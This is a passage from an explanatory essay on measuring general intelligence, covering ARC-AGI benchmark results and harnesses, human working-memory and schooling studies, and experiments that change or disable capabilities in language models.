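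ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, published the scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Language models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but the puzzles involve more steps and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said at an AI Engineer conference that the foundation had tested more than 400 people in person. The average person scored 60%, and at least two people solved each puzzle, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By November 2026, the best models scored more than 95%.

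Part of this progress may come from training on many similar puzzles rather than from more efficient learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on the third test, explains how a developer could train a model this way. The developer has a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the reasoning that worked and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, few types would be new to the model, even though it had never seen the private puzzles.

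The report's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The model received its puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet its reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC-AGI. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but not how much that raised its score.

Chollet suspects that developers prepared deliberately. In the web forum discussion *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, wjfox and funkervogt quote a Fast Company article in which he estimates that OpenAI spent "tens of millions" in 2025 on training for ARC-AGI-2. He calls this "preemptive brute forcing" because the developer tries to guess every possible task in advance. He also expected companies to do the same for the third test, at greater cost.

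### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026) replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions and no stated rules or goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. They have to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The first level is easy enough that a player can sometimes win it by luck. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

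The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. These show people the format, and ARC Prize never uses them for official scores. As a demonstration, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition. The two private sets are harder than the public one and have limited overlap with it. Outside researchers often have to use the public games. *Schema* (2026), for example, tests an AI agent on the 183 public levels because the private sets aren't available for general academic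 use.

### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who attended 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. They received about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and the same information as the AI models. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two people had finished it.

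ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but most people would probably score well below that on the private ones. Even on the public games, which are easier, participants finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each completed level, it is:

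level score = (human baseline actions / player's actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A model that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on that level, which can make up for slight inefficiency on another. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A game's total can't exceed the combined share of the levels the player finished.

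The rules push low scores even lower. A model that finished the first two of five levels, using twice as many actions as the baseline, would score (1 + 2) × 25% / 15, or 5%. The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up or got stuck, so on the hardest levels it reflects the better players. A model that matches it there has done better than most people who tried.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are related, because a player who understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves. But the number of actions measures only the experience a player gets during the test, not priors, the other term in the denominator of Chollet's formula. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would need fewer moves, as a keen gamer presumably would, and all of that advantage would count as efficiency in the score.

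Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action either. Chollet's paper lists computing, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency one might measure, and people still do far better than machines on some of them.

### From under 1% to 100%

The leading models did very badly at first. When ARC Prize launched the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. Slightly newer models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which also explains what went wrong in 160 recorded games.

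Most often, the models noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered within six moves that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should copy a pattern on the screen by turning the container and then dipping it. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. Winning one level didn't always help with the next. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept that theory on the second level, which required pushing shapes into matching places, and got no further.

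These are failures to learn from experience in models that could write complex software. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize reported that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. OpenAI announced the higher figure in *GPT-6 Astra*.

With the second harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it needed about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

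Other companies soon caught up. These are some of the scores, as percentages, from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Muse Spark Open | October | 89.0 | 57.5 | 0.42 |
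| Mercury 3 Preview | October | 88.5 | 61.8 | 0.17 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

The last column seems to mix results from different harnesses. GPT-6's 99.95% matches Astra's result with preserved reasoning, whereas GPT-5.6's 7.78% comes from the standard harness. An online commenter, intenex, quotes an estimate from the published scorecard that GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 30% with preserved reasoning. On that estimate, scores rose from about 8% to 63% with the standard harness and from about 30% to nearly 100% with preserved reasoning. Both gains are very large, but comparing 8% with nearly 100% exaggerates the improvement.

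ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, to measure how efficiently a system learns something new from core knowledge alone. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the puzzles but only 2.55% on the games. Muse Spark Open and Mercury 3 Preview also did well on the puzzles but scored less than 1% on the games. A high score on the puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model is an efficient learner in general, because such a model should have scored higher on the games.

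One explanation is that developers raised the puzzle scores by training models on similar puzzles. Another is that the games require abilities that the puzzles don't, such as exploring, choosing a goal and keeping track of a long series of events. The scoring rules may also hide some progress on the early levels. All three could be true, but in any case a model's score on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of how well it will learn a new game. That is a serious problem for anyone who took that score as a measure of general learning ability.

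### Memory in the model or the harness

In the standard harness, the model sees the current state of the game, reasons about it and writes a reply that ends with an action. The reply carries over to the next turn but the hidden reasoning behind it doesn't, so the model has to rely on its replies as notes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves that reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

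The difference was largest when Astra was set to low reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning generally helped with the standard harness, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct its understanding of the game at every turn, but it made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", switching to the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35% to 97%. That setting should have left little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the gain probably came partly from a better record of the game itself.

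Changing only the harness added 37 percentage points to Astra's best score, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with the improvement. But the Provider Adapter contains no information about any of the games. It keeps track of what has happened, and the model still has to discover the rules and plan its moves. The model therefore deserves some of the credit, just as a person with amnesia would if they played well after recovering their memory.

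Other harnesses supply much more. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The technical report takes this as evidence that a specially engineered harness doesn't help with games its designers haven't seen. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% came from the researchers. This objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, because it gave nearly perfect scores across games that its designers had presumably never seen.

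Preserving the model's reasoning between moves also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human participants could remember their earlier thinking. But some harnesses give models advantages that the participants didn't have. In a further test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code through a harness called PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. The participants had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

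ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It originally planned to allow no harness for official scores, because AGI wouldn't need task-specific help. It now publishes results from both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter results are of practical use because they show what a system can do with the memory its developer designed for it. The standard harness results still have some value, because deciding what to write down is a useful ability. But that ability is different from learning a game, and a low score doesn't show which of the two a system lacks.

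Neither harness tests lasting memory. A system that finishes a game in one session doesn't have to remember it next week, so a model could score 100% and still score zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework.

### Learning on the spot or practice on similar games

Astra must have learned something while playing. It could not look up the rules of the semi-private games, and it used too few actions to have won by trying moves at random. Its notes show it working out the rules. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several moving parts, the order in which to change them and the coordinates of the buttons that controlled them, using a shorthand it invented for that game. Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says that Astra's building them is vindicating, but that it is unknown how robust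 this ability is.

It is harder to determine how Astra became so good at learning games. It may have a general ability to make sense of unfamiliar situations, or OpenAI may have trained it on many games of this kind. The private games have different rules from the public ones, but a developer could generate similar games with a much wider range of rules. Games also suit reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether the player has won. In 2019, Chollet recommended that tests avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. Now that AI models can write games, that advice may be impossible to follow for any task simple enough to score automatically.

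The speed of the improvement is consistent with both explanations. Scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in less than six months, during which every company knew what the test looked like. But several companies also released much more capable models in that time, and improvements in reasoning and memory would have helped with the games anyway.

If Astra had become a much better learner in general, one might expect it to have improved on other tests too, but the evidence for this is mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points on a broad index of ability, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's index put Astra clearly in first place.

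The flat result on the first index is only weak evidence that the gain was specific to games. Most benchmarks test the skills a model has at release, and a better learner needn't start with more of them. Two law students can know equally little about tax on the first day of a course, even if one will learn it twice as fast. To find out whether Astra learns more efficiently in general, researchers would have to give it and an earlier model the same unfamiliar material in several fields and compare how much each one needed to learn it.

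A model that had practised on similar games could still have a real ability to learn new ones. People who have played many puzzle games pick up useful habits, such as testing one action at a time, and a model could acquire such habits in training. But by Chollet's formula, such a model would start with more priors and face less generalisation difficulty, so the same score would represent less intelligence. It would also be less likely to do well on unfamiliar tasks that weren't games.

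A high score on this test was probably the strongest evidence of general intelligence when the test was new, because hardly anyone had prepared for games like these. It becomes weaker evidence as companies have more time to prepare, even though the private games haven't changed.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By ARC Prize's measure, Astra learned the skills in these games more efficiently than most people. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks it might be, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

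Its main reason is that the games cover only a small part of what people can learn. They have a fixed format and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A new job usually has none of these features. A manager who takes over a failing restaurant has to decide what counts as success, and can't replay last month with a different menu.

ARC Prize also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer it hired for the project, made the same point in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, but added that as long as the benchmark remained unsolved, "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI".

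Failing these games does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, because most attempts by people at the public games also failed, and those people all had general intelligence. A score below 1% across 55 varied games is good evidence of a serious weakness in learning, but a score of 50% would not have been.

In 2019, Chollet suggested that a program that solved ARC-AGI-1 as well as people could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He also warned that this might prove as wrong as the old hopes for chess, especially if the test had unforeseen shortcuts. Models have since reached 98.5% on the test, and ARC Prize has built two harder ones. It is now considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and whether it can innovate without a set goal.

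Chollet nevertheless took Astra's result seriously. According to Pixel Magazine, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved up his forecast for AGI. He had expected companies to train specifically for the games, so he presumably thinks such training doesn't explain the whole result.

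## Finding causes by changing one capability at a time

ARC Prize ran the same model on the same games with two harnesses, so it could attribute the difference in scores to the harness. Most evidence about general intelligence comes instead from comparing people or models that differ in many ways, so the correlations can have several explanations.

For example, Kyllonen and Christal (1990) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between working memory and reasoning in four samples, and concluded that reasoning ability was little more than working memory. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) give other explanations for these correlations in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*. Good reasoning might improve working memory, or unmotivated people might do badly on both kinds of test. Some of the reasoning and memory tests also overlapped because both included arithmetic.

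A randomised experiment can rule out these explanations. If researchers toss a coin to decide who trains their working memory, the two groups will on average start with the same motivation, arithmetic and reasoning. If the trained group later reasons better, something about the training must have caused it.

If working memory is a cause of general intelligence, improving it should raise performance on many tasks that nobody practised, such as reading comprehension and mental arithmetic. If a capability is only a result, like knowing the law of trusts, improving it should change little else. Likewise, removing a cause should lower performance on many tasks, while removing a result should affect few.

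But adding a capability and removing it can have different effects. More memory may not help someone who already has enough, even if losing memory would be disastrous. And if a capability works by making learning easier, it can't have its full effect until the person or model has had time to learn with it.

### Training working memory

*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi and colleagues, 2008) tested whether training working memory raises fluid intelligence, as it should if working memory is a cause. Participants practised the dual n-back task. At each step, a square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter, and the player says whether either one matches the one from n steps earlier. The program raises n as the player improves. Four groups trained for about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, while comparison groups only took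 the tests. The paper reported that the trained participants gained more on tests of fluid reasoning than the comparison groups, and that gains were larger among those who trained longer.

The training improved people's memory for lists of digits, but not their reading span, which is how many items they can remember while also reading sentences. If a larger working memory had raised the reasoning scores, people should have improved on both memory tests.

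The comparison groups were a bigger problem. People who have spent weeks on brain training may expect to do better, and so try harder, than people who simply take a test twice. Later experiments therefore gave the comparison group some training too. In one that Hagemann and colleagues describe, the comparison group practised an n-back task that never got harder. After 20 days, the main group had improved by 44% at the trained task, but had gained no more than the comparison group on reasoning or on a different memory test. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013) compared 20 sessions of n-back training with 20 sessions of an attention task. Six months later, both groups were still better at their own task, but neither had improved at anything else compared with people who had not trained.

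*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training raised scores by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like the trained ones and by about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks. The average gain in reasoning, reading and arithmetic was less than 0.1. According to *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, adults gained 0.10 in nonverbal reasoning when the comparison group had done other training and 0.20 when it had not, so perhaps half of the larger figure came from expectations and similar effects. Even 0.10 may be too high, because in four of the five experiments with the largest gains, the comparison group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

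*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of many earlier reviews, including reviews of chess lessons, music lessons and video games. After the analysis allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect on distant tasks was zero, regardless of the program or the participants' age.

### What a failure to transfer can show

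These results are good evidence that the training programs don't make people more intelligent. They are weaker evidence that working memory isn't a cause of intelligence, because the training may have barely improved working memory. *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024) pooled 52 comparisons with 3,737 participants and found that scores on untrained memory tasks rose by only 0.18 standard deviations.

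Suppose that fluid ability correlates with working memory at 0.72, as one review found, and that the whole correlation exists because working memory improves reasoning. The expected gain in reasoning would then be:

0.18 × 0.72 = 0.13 standard deviations

An effect of 0.13 standard deviations is about two IQ points. An experiment would need more than 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Sala and colleagues put the typical group size at about 20. Pooling many experiments helps, but a true effect of 0.13 is still hard to distinguish from no effect plus some bias.

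Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found that, across studies, larger gains in working memory did not go with larger gains on distant tasks, which is more direct evidence against a causal link. Still, as *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* explains, a failure to transfer can mean that the training didn't work, that the link is weak, or that the researchers chose tests that don't match the ability they trained.

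Hagemann and colleagues instead made working memory temporarily worse by having sixty people solve difficult Raven's Matrices while doing a second task. Reasoning scores fell when the second task occupied the part of working memory that directs attention and manipulates information. Differences between the second tasks explained 15% of the variance in reasoning scores, compared with 40% of the variance in working memory scores when the researchers repeated the experiment with working memory tests in place of the matrices. They conclude that working memory affects reasoning but that other factors must matter too. A demanding second task also distracts people from the puzzles, so some of the 15% may come from distraction rather than the load on working memory.

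The best evidence that training can transfer comes from young children. *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned 31 first-grade classes (572 children) in Mainz, Germany, to working-memory training or normal lessons. The training took one lesson a day for five weeks, and the children thought it was ordinary schoolwork. At first, only their working memory improved. After six months they had also improved in geometry and on Raven's Matrices, and by the end of a year they were better at suppressing impulsive responses. These later gains ranged from 0.24 to 0.38 standard deviations. Three years on, the trained children were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school, although the researchers had this information for only 393 of the 572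 children.

These gains are surprisingly large for 25 lessons, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment. But the delay makes sense if working memory helps children learn, and it is roughly what the mutualism model would predict. Most training studies of children stop measuring within a few months, so they would have missed effects like these.

The direction of transfer could also help identify causes. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which n-back training improved people's processing of sentence structure more than practice with sentence structure improved their working memory. Working memory may be the broader ability, so that improving it helps more, or the n-back task may just be more demanding and therefore better training.

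### Adding a year of school

Schooling has much better evidence of raising test scores than working-memory training does. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates covering 615,812 people. More intelligent children tend to stay in school longer, so they included only studies that tried to separate this from the effect of school itself:

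| Design | Comparison | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test scores | People with similar scores in childhood who later had more or less education | 1.20 |
| Change in the law | People who had to stay in school longer and people who did not | 2.06 |
| School-entry date | Children close in age but a school year apart | 5.23 |

Changes in schooling laws come closest to an experiment. Between 1955 and 1972, different areas of Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times. Researchers compared the IQ scores of more than 100,000 men when they entered military service. Many boys would have stayed in school anyway, so the researchers divided the difference in average IQ by the difference in average schooling. They estimated that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by 3.7 points. A reform that raised average schooling by 0.2 years and average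 IQ by 0.74 points, for example, would give this estimate. The method assumes that the reform affected IQ only by keeping boys in school, and the estimate applies only to boys who would otherwise have left.

The other designs are weaker. Researchers who compare children on either side of a school-entry date must assume how much the older children would have improved with age alone, and none of these studies followed the children into adulthood. When researchers adjust for earlier scores, errors in the childhood test can distort the estimate. A child who had a bad day will look less able than they are, and may later seem to have gained from university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* (2024) found that the effect of higher education shrinks once the analysis allows for such errors.

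Schooling and intelligence seem to affect each other. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with each to estimate its effect on the other, and found effects of similar size in both directions. An extra year of schooling raised intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points. This method assumes that the variants associated with one don't affect the other by a separate route.

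A higher IQ score after more schooling could mean that schooling raised g, or just that it improved several specific skills. If schooling raised g, each test score should rise in proportion to the test's loading on g. For example, if g rose by 0.2 standard deviations, scores would rise by 0.16 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by 0.08 on one with a loading of 0.4.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested whether education improves general intelligence (g) or specific skills. They studied 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. The participants took ten tests at about 70, and the researchers compared three models of the scores. In the first, education affected the scores only through g. In the second, it also affected two tests directly. In the third, which fitted best,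 it affected seven tests directly and had no effect on g. The researchers concluded that education improves specific skills.

This evidence against a rise in g is not very strong, because all three models fitted the data well and nobody had assigned the participants to different amounts of schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle the question either, because most of the studies they combined used separate tests and did not estimate g.

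The seven tests were also varied, and included remembering stories, completing patterns and copying symbols quickly. Schooling can therefore make someone more broadly capable even if it improves each skill separately. The three tests it seemed not to affect all involve holding items in mind for a few seconds, for example to repeat digits backwards. So if schooling improves reasoning, it probably doesn't do so by expanding working memory.

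Schooling also changes too many things at once to identify the faculty responsible. A school year can raise people's scores on reasoning tests, but it includes reading, arithmetic, practice at sitting still and many tests, so we can't tell which part raised the scores.

### Changing what a model learns from

Researchers can run cleaner experiments on language models than on children. They can train two models in the same way except for one factor, or copy a trained model and train each copy differently.

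Many researchers have thought that learning to program makes a model better at reasoning. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) mentions possible reasons, such as code's consistent logic and lack of ambiguity. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tested this by training models with and without code while keeping the total amount of text the same. Removing code made the models much worse at programming, but the models trained with code scored 14% lower on harder mathematics and about 2% lower on two tests of common sense. Code made little difference on easier mathematics.

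*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models with 25%, 35% or 45% code in their training data. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on more code tended to score lower on HellaSwag, a test of predicting what happens next in everyday situations (a correlation of −0.94), and higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51).

When the total amount of training text is fixed, a model trained on more code is trained on less of something else. The 14% difference could come from the missing mathematics and prose, so these experiments don't show that code is bad for reasoning. Adding code without removing anything would increase the total training, which might improve the model's scores whatever the extra text was. Researchers can therefore only say whether code is better or worse than the text it replaced.

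In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material from the training text word by word. On medical text, their largest model did only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, but its other abilities suffered little. Medical knowledge therefore behaves like a result of general intelligence rather than a cause of it.

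Training data that contains no facts may be the most interesting kind for finding causes. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models that start by learning from patterns generated by simple programs, such as rows of cells that change according to fixed rules. These models later do better at language, code and mathematics. The patterns contain no facts or words, so extra knowledge can't explain the improvement.

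In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), small models were briefly trained on an abstract task that involved storing and manipulating items in memory. Afterwards, they learned more quickly to answer questions that require several linked facts, such as where a film director's mother was born. This benefit might not show up in a model's average error at predicting text.

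This looks like the result researchers hoped for from working-memory training in people. As with the German first-graders, the practice came early and the benefit appeared through later learning. But the models were small, and no one yet knows whether the effect would hold in a model trained on a thousand times more text.

### Training models on mathematics, puzzles and games

Developers can also improve one skill in a finished model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, took a model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model (supervised fine-tuning), and another learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. These are the average scores, as percentages:

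| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (4 tests) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (4 tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Both copies' large apparent gains in other kinds of reasoning come mostly from one planning test. The original model scored only 11% on it, possibly because it often didn't answer in the required form, and both copies scored more than 65%. On the other three tests, which cover science, programming and medicine, supervised fine-tuning raised the average only from 36.6 to 37.5, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46.2.

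The two copies ended up almost equally good at mathematics but very different at everything else. If skill at mathematics had caused the wider gains, both copies should have made them. Reinforcement learning more likely changed something that helps with both mathematics and other tasks. This may be how the model connects and questions its steps, since Huan and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, the copy trained by reinforcement learning differed from the original mainly in its use of words such as "but" and "so".

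Supervised fine-tuning may also have done damage that hid any benefit. On a test of recognising made-up statements, that copy's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A fall that steep may mean the copy had stopped giving usable answers rather than lost the ability.

Training on puzzles and games can help with mathematics too. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters improved on hard mathematics benchmarks after further training on logic puzzles alone. Its pretraining data presumably included plenty of mathematics, so the puzzles may have taught it to make better use of what it had already learned. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), a model trained on the arcade game Snake and a task about rotated objects got better at reasoning about images and text. Training on both helped more than training on either alone, as we would expect if the skills that transfer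 are the ones both tasks teach.

Transfer from games isn't guaranteed. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that a model rewarded only for winning may learn tricks that work in just one game. It therefore also rewards reasoning that looks useful elsewhere, which produced substantial gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. But rewarding general reasoning directly makes the experiment less informative about the effect of games.

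To find out which training transfers best, researchers have to start from the same model and use the same tests. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains copies of one small model on games, mathematics or code, then tests them on the same reasoning problems. Even then, the copies can differ both in how much they learned from their training and in how much of that learning transfers.

### Disabling parts of a model

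Researchers can also switch off part of a model, see which abilities fail, and switch it back on. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with six models and 46 tasks. For each task, they wrote pairs of problems that were nearly identical but had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each of the model's neurons (small computing units) contributed to the difference in the answer, and picked the top 0.1%. They then replaced the activity of those neurons on one problem with their activity on the other, and measured how accuracy fell on other tasks:

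| Neurons disabled | Fall on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Formal reasoning included arithmetic, logic and computer code, so some of the neurons that matter for one of these also matter for the others. The models seem to have several fairly broad abilities. Disabling the neurons for any one ability did not make a model much worse at everything, so the abilities probably do not all rely on the same small set of neurons.

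But the method would probably miss a truly general process. To solve either 86 + 15 or 86 + 16, a model has to keep track of the question and recognise what kind of answer is required. Neurons that do this would behave much the same on both problems, so the researchers would not have picked them. The study also looked only at neurons, not at attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

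Attention heads may not be fully specialised. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling heads linked to particular functions, such as recalling facts or reading an image, substantially reduced performance across several functions. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that 20 models rely on some of the same parts to work out what people think and what they mean by their words.

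Researchers can also weaken memorisation while leaving much of a model's reasoning intact. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes a way to remove the parts of a model's weights that mostly support reciting text. The edited models got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. This resembles the separation between crystallised and fluid ability in people. Arithmetic may have suffered because the models had partly learned it as a set of facts.

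All these experiments change parts of a model rather than capabilities. If one change makes both arithmetic and logic fail, the two may share some neurons without either causing the other. To show that arithmetic helps a model learn logic, researchers would have to change its arithmetic ability and then measure how well it learns logic.

### When other parts compensate

An ability can also survive the removal of one part of a model because another part takes over. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023), researchers disabled a layer that helped a model recall a fact, and later layers made up some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar but imperfect compensation in several other models. A part could therefore seem unimportant when removed even though it is important in normal use.

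Some of this apparent repair may come from parts of a model that lower the score of an answer when other parts raise it, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) discusses. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer, and another responds by subtracting 4, for a total of 6. If researchers disable the first part, the second stops subtracting, so the total falls to 0. The loss is 6 points instead of 10, which makes it look as though another part has taken over some of the first part's work, even though none has.

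Researchers who disable parts one at a time can also miss groups of parts that matter only together. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports 54 sets of attention heads, containing 4,600 heads in all, that made a model tell stories like a person with aphasia when a whole set was switched off. For 4,484 of those heads, leaving that one head on while the rest of its set was off was enough to undo the effect. Switching off heads one at a time would have revealed almost nothing about these sets.

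The damaged models also did worse outside storytelling. On 15 other test items, they typically got 4 right, while the intact models got 8.5. Disabling enough parts to remove one ability may therefore disable others that merely use the same parts.

### Causes in people and causes in machines

Playing chess and video games doesn't seem to make people better at distant tasks, but training on Snake and logic puzzles has made language models better at them. This may be because most adults already know how to check a step or try another approach, while a model fresh from pretraining often does neither. If so, the gains should be smaller in the leading models of 2026, which have had far more training of this kind than the models in these experiments.

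Han and colleagues chose their four kinds of task because different networks in the human brain support them, and found a similar division in models that had learned mainly by predicting text. But this similarity doesn't mean that improving one part would have the same effects in a model as in a brain.

The difference may matter most for memory. The training programs tried to slightly improve the working memory that participants already had. Giving lasting memory to a model that has none, such as GPT-5, would be closer to adding a missing capability than improving an existing one, so we can't infer much about its effects from the failure of memory training in adults.

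## What AGI claims assert and what they rest on

People who announce that an AI system is AGI usually point to things it has done, and seldom cite experiments that change one capability and measure the others. Often they don't explain what they are claiming. They may mean that the system has the results of general intelligence, such as expert knowledge of many subjects, that it has the causes, so that it could learn a job nobody had trained it for, or that it can do most of the work people do for pay.

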